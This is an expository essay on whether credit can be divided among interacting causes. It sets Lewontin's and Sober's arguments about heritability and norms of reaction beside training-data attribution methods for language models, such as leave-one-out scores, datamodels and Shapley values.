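# Dividing credit among interacting causes: heritability and training-data attribution

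## Traits, model abilities and the question of shares

In genetics, heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait, such as height, that is associated with genetic differences among members of a population. Training-data attribution is a much newer family of machine-learning methods for scoring how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. Both put numbers on how much credit each of many causes deserves for an outcome. Since at least the 1970s, geneticists and philosophers of biology have argued over whether such numbers make sense when causes interact, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the state of another.

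How much of a person's height is due to their genes? How much of a language model's few-shot ability, its skill at picking up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, is due to one document among the millions it learned from? Answering either question with a share treats the height or ability as a sum with one term per cause. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that the usual statistics cannot answer the question about genes when genes and environment interact. Whether the question about documents can be answered is still open, and the answer has financial consequences. Vincent, writing on data attribution, points out that many proposals for sharing the gains from AI assume some quantitative division of credit.

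### Variance and heritability

The height question is about one person, but heritability is based on variance in a population. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so one person's height alone has none. If two people are 160 and 180 centimetres tall, their mean height is 170, each is 10 away from it, and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100.

Analysis of variance is a method for splitting that number up. Suppose a grower has two strains of a plant and two plots, one with poor soil and one with rich, and grows each strain in each plot. Strain 1 reaches 10 cm in the poor plot and 14 in the rich one; strain 2 reaches 16 and 20. The mean is 15 and the variance 13. The strains average 12 and 18, which is 3 either side of the mean, so strain accounts for 3² = 9. The plots average 13 and 17, so soil accounts for 2² = 4. And 9 + 4 = 13, with nothing left over. Each factor has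 a main effect, meaning its effect averaged over the states of the other factor. The main effect of rich soil is a gain of 4 cm. (If the grower put several plants in each combination, plants of the same strain in the same plot would still differ a little, and that remainder counts as noise.)

Suppose strain 2 now responds better to good soil and reaches 28 cm in the rich plot instead of 20. The mean rises to 17 and the variance to 45, of which strain accounts for 25, soil for 16 and the interaction for 4, or about 9 per cent. The interaction's share is small even though rich soil adds 4 cm to strain 1 and 12 cm to strain 2, and its main effect of 8 cm matches neither gain. Geneticists are familiar with this gap between how causes interact and how much variance the interaction explains. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay in the newsletter The Infinitesimal, distinguishes biological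 interaction from interaction as a share of the variance. It starts with a trait that is the product of effects at two places in the genome, and finds that biological interaction mostly looks additive in the statistics. A small interaction term is therefore poor evidence that the causes work separately.

The heights themselves carry more information than the shares computed from them. A genotype's norm of reaction is the full table, or curve, of outcomes it produces across environments. Here it is (10, 14) for strain 1 and (16, 28) for strain 2.

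Heritability is a share of a trait's total variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry gives two versions. Broad heritability is all the genetic variance over the total variance, V_G / V_P. Narrow heritability is V_A / V_P, where V_A counts only the gene effects that add up. In the entry's example, a gene has two variants, A and a. Organisms with two copies of a are 1 unit high, and those with one or two copies of A are 2 units high, because A is dominant. If the variants are equally common and mating is random, the genetic variance is 3/16. Crediting every copy of A with a fixed half unit accounts for 2/16, and dominance, an interaction between the two copies, accounts for the other 1/16. If the environment also contributes 1/16, the total variance is 4/16, so broad heritability is 3/4 and narrow heritability is 2/4. *Heritability* (2026), a paper on counterfactual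 definitions of the measure, states the additive part more formally, as the least-squares projection of the expected trait onto linear functions of the genotype. This is the best prediction that gives each gene variant one score and adds the scores up.

Real traits need a longer ledger. The encyclopedia's full equation for the variance of a trait is

V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E + V_G×E + COV(G,E).

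V_D is the variance from dominance, V_I from interaction between genes at different places in the genome (epistasis), V_E from environment, and V_G×E from interaction between genes and environment, as with the plants. A separate term, the covariance between genotype and environment, covers cases where the two are correlated, for example when plants that tend to grow large also root in richer soil.

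Human geneticists can't clone people and raise the copies in different homes, so they turned to twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, and a simple formula estimates heritability by doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations. If the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55 (the encyclopedia's illustrative figures), heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. This means that genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variance in height among those twins. It does not mean that 144 of somebody's 180 centimetres came from their genes, though people do confuse the two. The formula also leaves out non-additive genetic variance, and Douglas Falconer, the geneticist after whom it is named, rejected it for that reason.

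Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes how much of an outcome a cause contributed from how much difference it made, meaning how much the outcome would have changed had the cause been otherwise. The table doesn't show how much of the 28 cm plant's height its strain contributed, but it does show the difference strain made. Replacing the plant with one of strain 1 would reduce the height by 14 cm in the rich plot and by 6 cm in the poor plot. So even the difference made can be measured only against a set of alternatives and their frequencies. If the grower had used only the poor plot, strain would account for all of the variance, with no change to any gene.

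### What a language model gets from documents

A language model starts as a network with random weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Its developer gathers a corpus of documents and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens or more. Every document changes the same weights, and each change depends on the earlier ones, so no document's contribution is stored separately in the finished model.

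In-context learning happens after training, while the model's weights are frozen. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, with the favourable ones labelled "foo" and the hostile ones "bar", followed by a fifth review with no label. A model that labels the fifth correctly must have taken the rule from the prompt, because nothing in its training ties "foo" to praise. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with in-weights learning, in which a model learns slowly, from many examples, by changing its weights. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, acquires in-context learning although it is neither designed nor explicitly trained to do so, and researchers therefore want to know which parts of the training data deserve the credit.

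Part of the mechanism is known. An induction head is a component of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In a text of the form A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. If an unfamiliar surname follows "Professor" on page one, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict the same surname after "Professor" on page two, even if the name never occurred in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, traces this research to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues.

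### Scoring the documents

The simplest score for a training example is its leave-one-out effect, which is the model's behaviour when trained on all the data minus its behaviour when trained without that example. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, write it as f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), where S is a training set, i is the example and f measures the trained model's behaviour. Because the effect varies with S, researchers often average it over many random choices of S.

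Retraining once per document takes a lot of compute, and most alternatives are meant to avoid it or to catch what it misses. An influence function uses calculus to estimate how behaviour would change if one example had slightly more or less weight in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern neural networks in 2017. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the datamodel, which predicts the outcome of training from only a list of the examples included. A linear datamodel gives each example one fixed score and adds up the scores of the included examples. The additive share is the fraction of the variance in behaviour, across random training subsets, that a linear datamodel captures.

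The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an example's added value over every order in which the examples might have joined the training set. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a remedy for leave-one-out scores, which overlook interactions between data points. Suppose two documents together raise a model's accuracy by 40 points. If they are complements, and neither has any effect alone, removing either one lowers accuracy by 40 points, so the leave-one-out effects add up to 80. If they are substitutes, and either alone would produce the full gain, removing one changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0. The Shapley value is 20 points for each document in both cases, which gives the correct total but doesn't distinguish a document that the ability depends on from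 one that it could do without.

Most of this work assumes what *LMD3* (2024) calls the "data attribution hypothesis", that a given behaviour traces back to specific training examples that make up a small part of the corpus. That may hold when a model quotes a phone number, but it is less obvious for an ability.

Credit for a model's ability may belong to properties of the training corpus as a whole, or of its arrangement, rather than to individual documents. One such property is burstiness, where items are frequent in some stretches of data and rare elsewhere, as when a character's name fills one novel and is absent from the next thousand books. Another is a skewed class distribution, in which a few classes are very common and many are rare. Under the simplest form of Zipf's law, which many natural languages roughly follow, the hundredth most common word appears a hundredth as often as the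 most common one. Chan and colleagues attribute in-context learning to properties of this kind, working together with the transformer architecture. Removing any one document from a large corpus leaves these properties practically unchanged.

### How the two cases line up

| Genetics | Language models |
|---|---|
| Trait (height) | Measured ability (accuracy on few-shot tasks) |
| Genes | Documents included in training |
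| Population | The range of training sets that the developer might have used |
| Gene-gene interaction | Document-document interaction |
| Environment | Architecture, random seed and the rest of training |
| Narrow heritability | Additive share |

This analogy still needs to be tested. No published work appears to apply it to training-data attribution, though several come near. *Model Medicine* (2026) sets out a "Behavioral Genetics of AI" in which the weights are the genotype and the prompt and deployment context are the environment. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) uses the same mapping and likens the model to the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows defences only when it meets certain cues. Both papers concern how a trained model responds to a prompt, whereas the credit question concerns how training documents shape the weights.

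The table puts training documents in the place of genes because a genome and a training set have a similar structure. Both are long lists of discrete units, any of which might have been different or absent, and researchers in both fields want one score per unit. Saunshi and colleagues write a training set as a string of +1s and −1s that mark each example as present or absent. The pairing is not the obvious one, because data belong on the nurture side of the debate over nature and nurture in language learning. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) reviews that debate and adds that every learner is, by logical necessity, both innately primed and data-driven.

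The match in the population row is looser. Geneticists study populations that exist, while a model has only one actual training set, so the researcher has to invent the others. Saunshi and colleagues include each example in the training set independently with probability p. They acknowledge that, mathematically, behaviour at p = 0.5 could be very different from behaviour at p = 0.6, but they expect that for real networks it mostly is not.

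Interactions between training documents are easy to find. According to *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the open language model OLMo still leaned liberal and tended to present both sides of an issue after fine-tuning on coding problems alone. Training on a narrow subset of the data brought back most of its general assistant-like behaviours. These documents look like substitutes for one another, so their leave-one-out scores would be close to zero.

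The environment row has its own interaction problem, apart from documents. A random seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it meets the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and finds that training is highly consistent overall, with some outlier runs. Small differences remain. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) object that traditional attribution methods ignore these differences, and propose predicting the distribution of outputs that one dataset can yield. Saunshi and colleagues average out the differences by repeating the training on each subset some 10 to 50 times.

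Splitting the randomness in training into shares does not work. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines three sources of randomness in image classifiers: starting weights, data order, and random alterations to the images. Over 4,000 runs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158 per cent, against 0.160 per cent when all three varied. Any one source was enough to produce the full spread, so crediting each with the variation it produces alone would give shares that add up to nearly 300 per cent.

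Totals above 100 per cent can also come from poor experimental design. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) applies analysis of variance to models adapted to Bashkir, a Turkic language, and scores them on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The adaptation method explains 73 per cent of the variance, architecture 54 and seed 13, a total of 140. The analysis took the factors one at a time, but method and architecture overlapped because the smaller GPT-2 models got only full fine-tuning and the larger generative models got only a less computationally demanding technique. It therefore counted the same differences twice. The same problem arises with the plants that seek out richer soil. The standard remedy is to cross the factors, so that every architecture is tested with every method.

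Norms of reaction for human traits mostly can't be measured, since nobody knows the full range of relevant genes and environments, let alone how to combine them at will. Model developers can measure the equivalent for their models, because they can train the same architecture on any subset of documents, with any seed, as often as they can afford. This is too expensive for the largest models, so researchers run the experiments on small ones and extrapolate.

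## The argument that interacting causes have no shares

Lewontin's case against dividing up causes grew out of a dispute over intelligence tests. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published a long article on IQ and schooling. He repeated its main claims in a short retrospective with the same title, *How much can we boost IQ and scholastic achievement?* (Jensen, 1978). He wrote that individual variation in IQ is largely genetic, and called it a reasonable hypothesis that genes may be strongly implicated in the average gap between white and black Americans.

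*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman 2022), a review of Lewontin's work on race and heredity, describes how Jensen inferred a genetic cause for the gap between two populations from the high heritability of IQ among people of European ancestry. Lewontin answered in 1970 with an example about plants. Suppose two plant populations are each so inbred that neither contains any genetic variation, but they differ genetically from one another. Heritability is zero within each, and the difference between their averages is entirely genetic. Now suppose that all the variation within each population is genetic, but one grows in worse conditions. Heritability is 100 per cent within each, and the difference between the averages can be entirely environmental. We therefore cannot infer the cause of a gap between groups from heritability within them.

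In *Interpretation of Heritability*, Jensen (1972) accepted that a heritability estimate doesn't carry over to populations or conditions outside the sample, and that a highly heritable trait can still change. He also accepted that heritability within groups doesn't prove a genetic difference between them, but he held that it makes one more likely.

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who gave variance its name, had warned much earlier against loose phrases about the "percentage of causation", which blur the distinction between the individual and the population. The warning appears in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (Fisher 1918), in the same passage that divides variance between two independent causes. If the causes separately produce standard deviations (the square root of the variance) of 3 and 4, together they produce a standard deviation of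 5, because the variances add: 9 + 16 = 25. One can therefore ascribe 36 per cent of the variance to the first cause and 64 per cent to the second.

Even the percentages that Fisher allowed assume that the causes add rather than, for example, multiply, as Moran (1966) points out in *Commentary on Fisher*. In the 1930s the biologist Lancelot Hogben pressed Fisher on what happens when genotypes respond differently to the environment. Fisher replied that he saw the point and agreed that the analysis "only considers additive effects" (quoted in Lu and Bourrat, 2022, *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*).

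### The wall and the mortar

The 1970 reply dealt with one bad inference. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) criticizes the method behind that inference. It begins by separating two questions that people ask about causes.

Sometimes a case could have any of several alternative causes. A doctor may want to know whether a child's disorder comes from two copies of a rare harmful gene or from an unlucky combination of many ordinary genes and the child's surroundings. In principle that question has an answer, and parents need it because the risk to their next child depends on it. But often the causes act together. Everyone's height comes from genes at work in a particular sequence of environments, so asking whether genes or environment produced it mistakenly treats them as alternatives. Lewontin traces the argument over nature and nurture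 to this confusion.

When causes interact, Lewontin writes, it is "conceptually impossible" to put a quantity on each one's part in an individual event. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can fairly measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to divide a plant's height between water and fertilizer, or to credit some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

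Counting each man's bricks works for the two bricklayers because each would lay the same bricks without the other, so the wall would be shorter by exactly that number if he were absent. But if the mortar mixer were absent, there would be no wall.

### Why the equation always balances

Statisticians had a way round this. They stopped asking about an individual's height and asked about its deviation from the average height in the population. In Lewontin's notation:

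Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's height and m the population mean. G is the average height of everyone with the same genotype, and E the average of everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the deviation that the two averages don't account for, and e is individual noise.

The 28 cm plant in the grower's trial was 11 cm taller than the trial's mean of 17 cm. Strain 2 averaged 22 cm and the rich plot averaged 21 cm, so strain accounts for 5 of the 11 extra centimetres, soil for 4, and their interaction for the remaining 2.

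Lewontin objects that the equation is a tautology. GE is defined as whatever remains after the averages, and e as whatever remains after that, so the two sides balance for any numbers. Every term is also in centimetres of height, and the 4 cm for soil involves no measurement of nitrogen or water. A figure close to zero could mean that the plots were nearly identical, or that they were very different but these strains don't react to soil. To tell which, the grower would need a function that gives height for each value of a measured quantity, such as temperature, and the equation doesn't contain one.

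Genetic variance may likewise be small either because a gene barely affects the trait or because it has a very large effect but everyone in the population carries the same version. Lu and Bourrat reply that this is a fault only if one expects the analysis to uncover mechanisms, when its purpose is to trace the variation in one population. That is fair to the method, but a doctor or teacher who wants to change a trait needs to know which case it is. Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still respond completely to a simple change of environment. Treatments for inborn errors of metabolism depend on this.

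The averages are a bigger problem than the tautology. G is an average over the environments the population occupies, and E is an average over the genotypes it contains. If the mix of environments or genotypes changes, every term in the equation can change.

### Genotypes that cross

Lewontin held that the real object of study is the norm of reaction. He drew eight pairs of norms as lines on a graph. In several pairs the lines cross, so neither genotype is better in every environment. In the simplest crossing case, genotype 1 gives 10 in environment A and 20 in environment B, while genotype 2 gives 20 in A and 10 in B.

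If both genotypes and both environments are equally common, half the population is at 10 and half at 20, so the mean is 15 and the variance is 25. Each genotype averages 15, and so does each environment. The main effects of genotype and environment therefore each explain 0 per cent of the variance, and their interaction explains all of it.

If environment A makes up 90 per cent of cases, genotype 1 averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and genotype 2 averages 19. Each is 4 away from the mean of 15, so genotype accounts for 4² = 16 of the total variance of 25, or 64 per cent. If A makes up 99 per cent, the averages are 10.1 and 19.9, and genotype accounts for 4.9² = 24.01, or 96 per cent. In general, when A has frequency p and the genotypes are equally common, the genetic share is (2p − 1)².

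If instead genotype 1 makes up 90 per cent of the population and the environments are equally common, environment explains 64 per cent and genotype nothing.

| Cases in environment A | Cases with genotype 1 | Genotype | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 99% | 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 39% | 39% | 22% |

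Every row of the table uses the same four numbers. A researcher who studied only the population in the third row would report an almost wholly genetic trait, and one who studied only the population in the fourth would report an environmental trait with no genetic main effect. Lewontin concluded that genetic variance depends on the distribution of environments and environmental variance on the distribution of genotypes, so the apparent separation of causes is "a pure illusion".

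A complete census would also give the 96 per cent in the third row, so the figure is not a sampling error.

Conversely, different norms of reaction can produce similar heritabilities. Lu and Bourrat give two examples, each with three environments. Genotype 1 gives 5, 10 and 15 in both examples. Genotype 2 gives 15, 20 and 25 in the first, and 27, 20 and 13 in the second. In both, the genotypes average 10 and 20, and the genetic variance is 25. Heritability is 60 per cent in the first example and 50 per cent in the second. Yet switching from genotype 1 to genotype 2 adds 10 in every environment in the first example, while in the second it adds 22 in one environment, adds 10 in the next and subtracts 2 in the last.

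### Removing a cause can increase the variance

If the shares separated the causes, removing one cause should remove its share. Jensen had explained genetic variance in this way, as the variation that would remain if the environment were held constant. Lewontin specifically identifies this explanation as a mistake.

The grower's plants show why. In the version with interaction, strain 1 reached 10 cm in poor soil and 14 in rich, and strain 2 reached 16 and 28. The total variance was 45, of which soil accounted for 16. If the grower removes the variation in soil by making every plot rich, the heights are 14 and 28, the mean is 21, and the variance rises to 7² = 49. If the grower makes every plot poor instead, the heights are 10 and 16 and the variance falls to 9. The average of 49 and 9 is 29, which is 45 − 16, so soil's share is the correct reduction in variance when averaged over the two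 ways of removing the variation, but not for either one alone.

To predict the result, the grower needs to know the norms of reaction, the current frequencies of strains and soils, and which soil will be kept. A grower who knows these doesn't need the shares.

Lewontin also points out that genotype and environment may be correlated, as with the plants that root in richer soil. The crossing example leaves this out. Among people, the correlation can arise from how others treat a visible trait. He imagines a causal path from the metabolism of tryptophan, an amino acid, to melanin, then to skin colour, to discrimination in hiring, and to a lower income. An analysis of variance would count all of this as heritability of economic success.

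Freese (2006), commenting on the reprint of Lewontin's paper, notes that a new medical treatment may lower the heritability that comes from a disease's direct biological causes. It may also raise the disease's heritability if genes influence the psychological traits and social circumstances that determine who benefits fully from the treatment.

### Four reasons for assuming that effects add

Lewontin allows that the analysis of variance does estimate how the causes work in one case, when the norms of reaction are parallel, so that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The lines needn't be straight. Much therefore depends on whether researchers are justified in assuming this additivity, and Lewontin examines their reasons.

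One argument for assuming that causes add is simplicity. Its proponents hold that, without evidence either way, Occam's razor favours an additive model, and that interactions will usually be minor corrections. Lewontin calls this prejudice, and gives a reason to expect the opposite in some systems. A system far from equilibrium shows large main effects from the forces that drive it, but as it settles down the main effects disappear and interactions predominate. Selection has this effect on genetic variation because it uses up the additive part. Jensen (1975), in *The Meaning of Heritability in the Behavioral Sciences*, makes the same observation about selection. Lewontin admits that it isn't clear how the point carries over to genes and environments.

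Another defence is that additivity is a first approximation, like the tangent to a curve. But a tangent is a good approximation only near the point where it touches the curve, which here is the population's own mean. The defence therefore doesn't support claims about other populations, which were the claims in dispute.

The interaction term can be small even when the causes do not add, although researchers also cite small terms in their data as evidence that they do. In the third row of the table, interaction accounts for 4 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would drop, yet the norms cross completely. Restricting the range of environments tends to shrink the interaction term, and natural populations usually occupy a restricted range.

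Lewontin's last reason is convenience. Jensen had published a hypothetical graph of IQ against the richness of the environment, in which the lines for different genotypes spread apart as the environment improved and never crossed. If the graph were right, better schooling for everyone would widen the differences in IQ between people. Lewontin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for the graph.

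Lewontin's own evidence comes from data on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944. He redrew the data as norms of reaction. Each line on his graph shows how well larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C when they had two identical copies of one fourth chromosome from a natural population. Breeders can produce many flies with the same pair, so they can test the same genotype at each temperature. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, probably because they carried two copies of a single harmful gene. For most, survival varied with temperature by very different amounts, and their lines crossed repeatedly.

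This is good evidence against assuming additivity by default. It is weaker evidence about how often additivity fails in nature, because flies with two identical copies of a chromosome are unusual, and the pairing exposes defects that a second, different copy would often mask. Little more data came later. Shen and Feldman describe experiments by Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta, who counted bristles on the same species and found that the effect of temperature differed between strains.

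### Taylor's criticism

Peter Taylor, who studies how scientists reason about heredity, agrees with Lewontin that the results of an analysis of variance depend on the varieties and places in the trial, but objects to how Lewontin illustrates the point. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, distinguishes statistical effects from measurable factors. An effect is a difference between averages, such as the extra height of plants in one plot. A measurable factor is something like the amount of nitrogen in the soil or the version of a gene. A researcher can compute all the effects in an analysis of variance without identifying any factors.

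One of Lewontin's later examples uses the kind of language his 1974 paper argued against. He imagines two inbred plant varieties, each grown in the same series of soils. Variety 1 does at least as well as variety 2 in every soil, and Lewontin calls the gap between them entirely genetic because both met identical soils. Taylor invents heights to fit Lewontin's diagram, giving variety 1 heights of 4, 7, 2 and 1 and variety 2 heights of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The gap is therefore 1 in the first soil, 4 in the second, 1 in the third and 0 in the fourth. Either different genes are at work in different soils, or the same genes have different effects, so the gap isn't purely genetic in either case. In an analysis of variance of these heights, location accounts for 69 per cent of the variation, variety for 15 per cent and their interaction for 15 per cent.

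Taylor finds a subtler version of the problem in the 1974 graphs, which plot a single environmental variable on the horizontal axis (temperature, in the fly data). The graphs give readers the impression that once researchers have found an environmental effect, they can easily tie it to a measurable quantity. Fly breeders can do this because they control the temperature, but researchers who study human behaviour usually can't. They know that people in one group of homes score higher than people in another, but not which of the many differences between the homes matter, or whether the same ones matter for everybody.

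The charge is a little unfair to the 1974 paper, which states plainly that the analysis contains no measure of genes or environments. But the graphs do make norms of reaction look easier to obtain than they are, which affects Lewontin's positive proposal more than his criticism. A table of named soils is enough to show that shares are unstable, but predicting what will happen in a new soil requires knowing which properties of the old ones made the difference.

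### Local shares and impossible shares

Lewontin's paper draws two conclusions, and the more modest one is better supported. It is that shares of variance are local to a population. The example of the crossing genotypes proves this, because the same causal table yields shares of 0, 64 or 96 per cent depending only on how common each environment is. Jensen accepted that heritability belongs to a particular population, and so do later defenders of heritability such as Egeland, who argues that it can be local and still carry causal information.

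Shares can be local even when causes don't interact. In the first version of the grower's trial, where the effects of soil and strain add, strain accounted for 9 of the 13 units of variance, or 69 per cent. If nine-tenths of the plants had been in poor soil, the variance from soil would have fallen from 4 to 1.44 and strain's share would have risen to 86 per cent, although the strains would still have differed by 6 cm in either soil.

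The stronger conclusion is that no one can assign shares in an individual case, even in principle. The arithmetic of variance cannot establish this, because a single case has no variance. Lewontin bases it on his example of the wall and the mortar.

Jensen disagreed with this argument. His 1972 paper estimates a person's "genetic value" by multiplying the person's deviation from the mean by the heritability and adding the mean back. With a mean IQ of 100 and a heritability of 0.75, someone who scores 80 has an estimated genetic value of 85, so the formula attributes 15 of the 20 points below the mean to genes. This estimate is an average over people with the same score, and Jensen acknowledged its margin of error. But it can't describe the causes of one person's score when causes interact. Take a plant of genotype 1 in environment A, with a height of 10, and let both genotypes and both environments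 be equally common. The heritability calculated from the main effect of genotype is zero, so the formula attributes none of the plant's 5 units below the mean to its genotype, even though the other genotype would have doubled its height.

That plant also shows that we can analyze individual cases. It would have reached 20 with either the other genotype or environment B, but stayed at 10 with both. These answers are exact, and they concern what Sober calls the difference made. The differences aren't additive, because each change would add 10 on its own but the two together would add nothing.

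Lewontin's word "interact" covers two situations, which Lu and Bourrat distinguish. In the everyday sense, both causes are necessary, while in the statistical sense, the effect of one depends on the state of the other. In the additive version of the grower's trial there is no statistical interaction, and strain 2 adds 6 cm in either soil. Even so, we can't say how much of a 20 cm plant came from its strain, because a plant can't exist without a genotype and so there is no zero to measure from. Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, makes this point about organisms in general. It is the part of the stronger claim that holds up best, and it applies whether or not the effects add.

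A developer can leave out a training document and still get a working model, so documents have a zero point, which makes them more like a bricklayer's bricks than like a genotype. Statistical interaction is still an obstacle, and Bourrat notes that it makes interacting causes hard to describe with one number, in heritability and elsewhere. Document scores also depend on the comparison set, much as heritability does. Credit can still be divided among documents, because the Shapley value always splits a joint gain into shares that add up to the total. Lewontin's argument can therefore show at most that the causal facts don't favour one rule of division over another. For two documents that help only when used together, each one's leave-one-out score is twice its Shapley value, though both rules are applied to the same four outcomes (training on neither document, on each alone, and on both).

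## The reply that differences can be apportioned

Physicists routinely divide an outcome among its causes. Sober (1994) opens *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate, and asks which accounts for more of the acceleration. The masses determine the gravitational force, the charges determine the electrical force, and Newton's second law gives the acceleration each force produces. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 5, in the same direction. Together they accelerate it at 8, of which gravity contributes 3.

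The figure of 3 for gravity could mean that gravity would have produced an acceleration of 3 by itself, or that it made a difference of 3, since without it the acceleration would have been 5 instead of 8. The two amounts are equal because forces obey what John Stuart Mill called the composition of causes, in which the joint result is the sum of what each cause would have produced alone.

### Jane's height

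Sober then turns to a person, Jane, and asks how much of her height came from her genes. Suppose she is 170 cm tall. To copy the physicist's method, we would need her height with her genes and no environment, and her height with her environment and no genes. Jane wouldn't exist in either case, so both heights are zero. They don't add up to 170 cm, so the question of how much her genes contributed has no answer.

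The question about difference still has one. If Jane had grown up in the same environment with some other specified set of genes, she would have reached some definite height, and we could compare it with 170. But nothing about Jane tells us which other genes to imagine. Sober calls an answer local if it depends only on facts about the individual case. (Geneticists use the word differently, and call a heritability estimate local when it holds only for one population.) For the particle and for Jane, the two questions come out like this:

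| | The particle | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each cause contribute? | Has a local answer | Has no answer |
| Which cause made more difference? | Has the same local answer | Has an answer, which depends on the population |

Sober shows the dependence on population with a table of three genotypes and three environments. With invented heights in centimetres, such a table might look like this:

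| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| Genotype 2 | 150 | 170 | 170 |
| Genotype 3 | 170 | 190 | 190 |

Jane has genotype 2 and grew up in environment 2. In a population with genotypes 1 and 2 and environments 1 and 2, genes make no difference to height and environment makes a difference of 20 cm. In a population with genotypes 2 and 3 and environments 2 and 3, environment makes no difference and genes make a difference of 20 cm. Jane could belong to either population with the same genes, upbringing and height.

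The causes in this table don't interact. Genotype 3 adds 20 cm in every environment, which is the additivity that Lewontin required before we could learn how causes work from an analysis of variance. So additivity isn't enough for a local answer about Jane.

Additivity isn't necessary either. Sober imagines that people grow by accumulating "height particles", some from their genes and the rest from their environment. We could then sort Jane's particles by origin and find that perhaps 100 cm of her height came from her genes and 70 from her environment. The count would be a fact about Jane alone. It would hold even if genes and environment interacted, with genes releasing more particles in well-fed children. Likewise, we can count the bricks that each of two men lays even if one of them works faster in company. A local answer requires each cause to deliver something that stays separate in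 the result. Real growth doesn't meet this requirement, because a child's cells build proteins from dietary amino acids to a genetic template, so each protein comes from both sources.

Another of Sober's examples, a cannon, shows that the obstacle also arises outside biology, even when we know the relevant law exactly. A cannonball's distance depends on its muzzle speed, v, and the angle of the barrel, θ. Over flat ground, ignoring air resistance, it travels v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, with g rounded to 10, the ball lands 1,000 metres away. We can't say how many of those metres the angle contributed, because a ball with no speed goes nowhere at any angle.

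We can say how far the shot would have gone with a different speed or angle. Halving the speed would have shortened it by 750 metres, and lowering the barrel to 15 degrees would have shortened it by 500, so speed made more difference relative to those alternatives. If the alternative angle were 5 degrees instead, the shot would have been about 826 metres shorter, and the angle would have made more difference.

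Sober thus concludes that we can't say how much each cause contributed to Jane's height, as Lewontin argued about the wall and the mortar. We can still say which cause made more difference, but the answer depends on facts outside Jane.

### Heritability as a causal measure

Most philosophers who defend a causal reading of heritability are content with an answer of that second kind. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) contrasts Lewontin with Neven Sesardic, a philosopher who defends the use of heritability in human genetics, and suggests that they use different concepts of genetic causation and have different motives and contexts in mind. Much of the dispute becomes milder once we ask which concept each side is using.

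On the interventionist account of causation, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, C causes O if changing C, and nothing else at the time, would change O. By this definition, genes and environments are both causes of most traits. To compare them, Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, measures how much we would learn about the outcome by setting the value of one cause. Bourrat calls this the cause's range of influence and expresses it in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

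Bourrat's example of skin cancer risk has four genotypes, four levels of exposure to ultraviolet light and four levels of risk, all equally common. People with genotypes 1, 2 and 3 are spread evenly over the same three levels of risk, and people with genotype 4 are always at the fourth. Identifying a person's level of risk takes 2 bits of information. Setting the genotype provides 0.81 of those bits, and setting the exposure provides 1. Bourrat defines the heritability of this trait as 0.81 / 2, or about 40 per cent.

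In a population where no one has genotype 4, genotype gives no information about risk, and heritability is zero. In a population where no one has genotype 1 and the other three are equally common, genotype supplies 0.92 of about 1.98 bits, and heritability is 46 per cent. Each genotype has the same effect in both populations.

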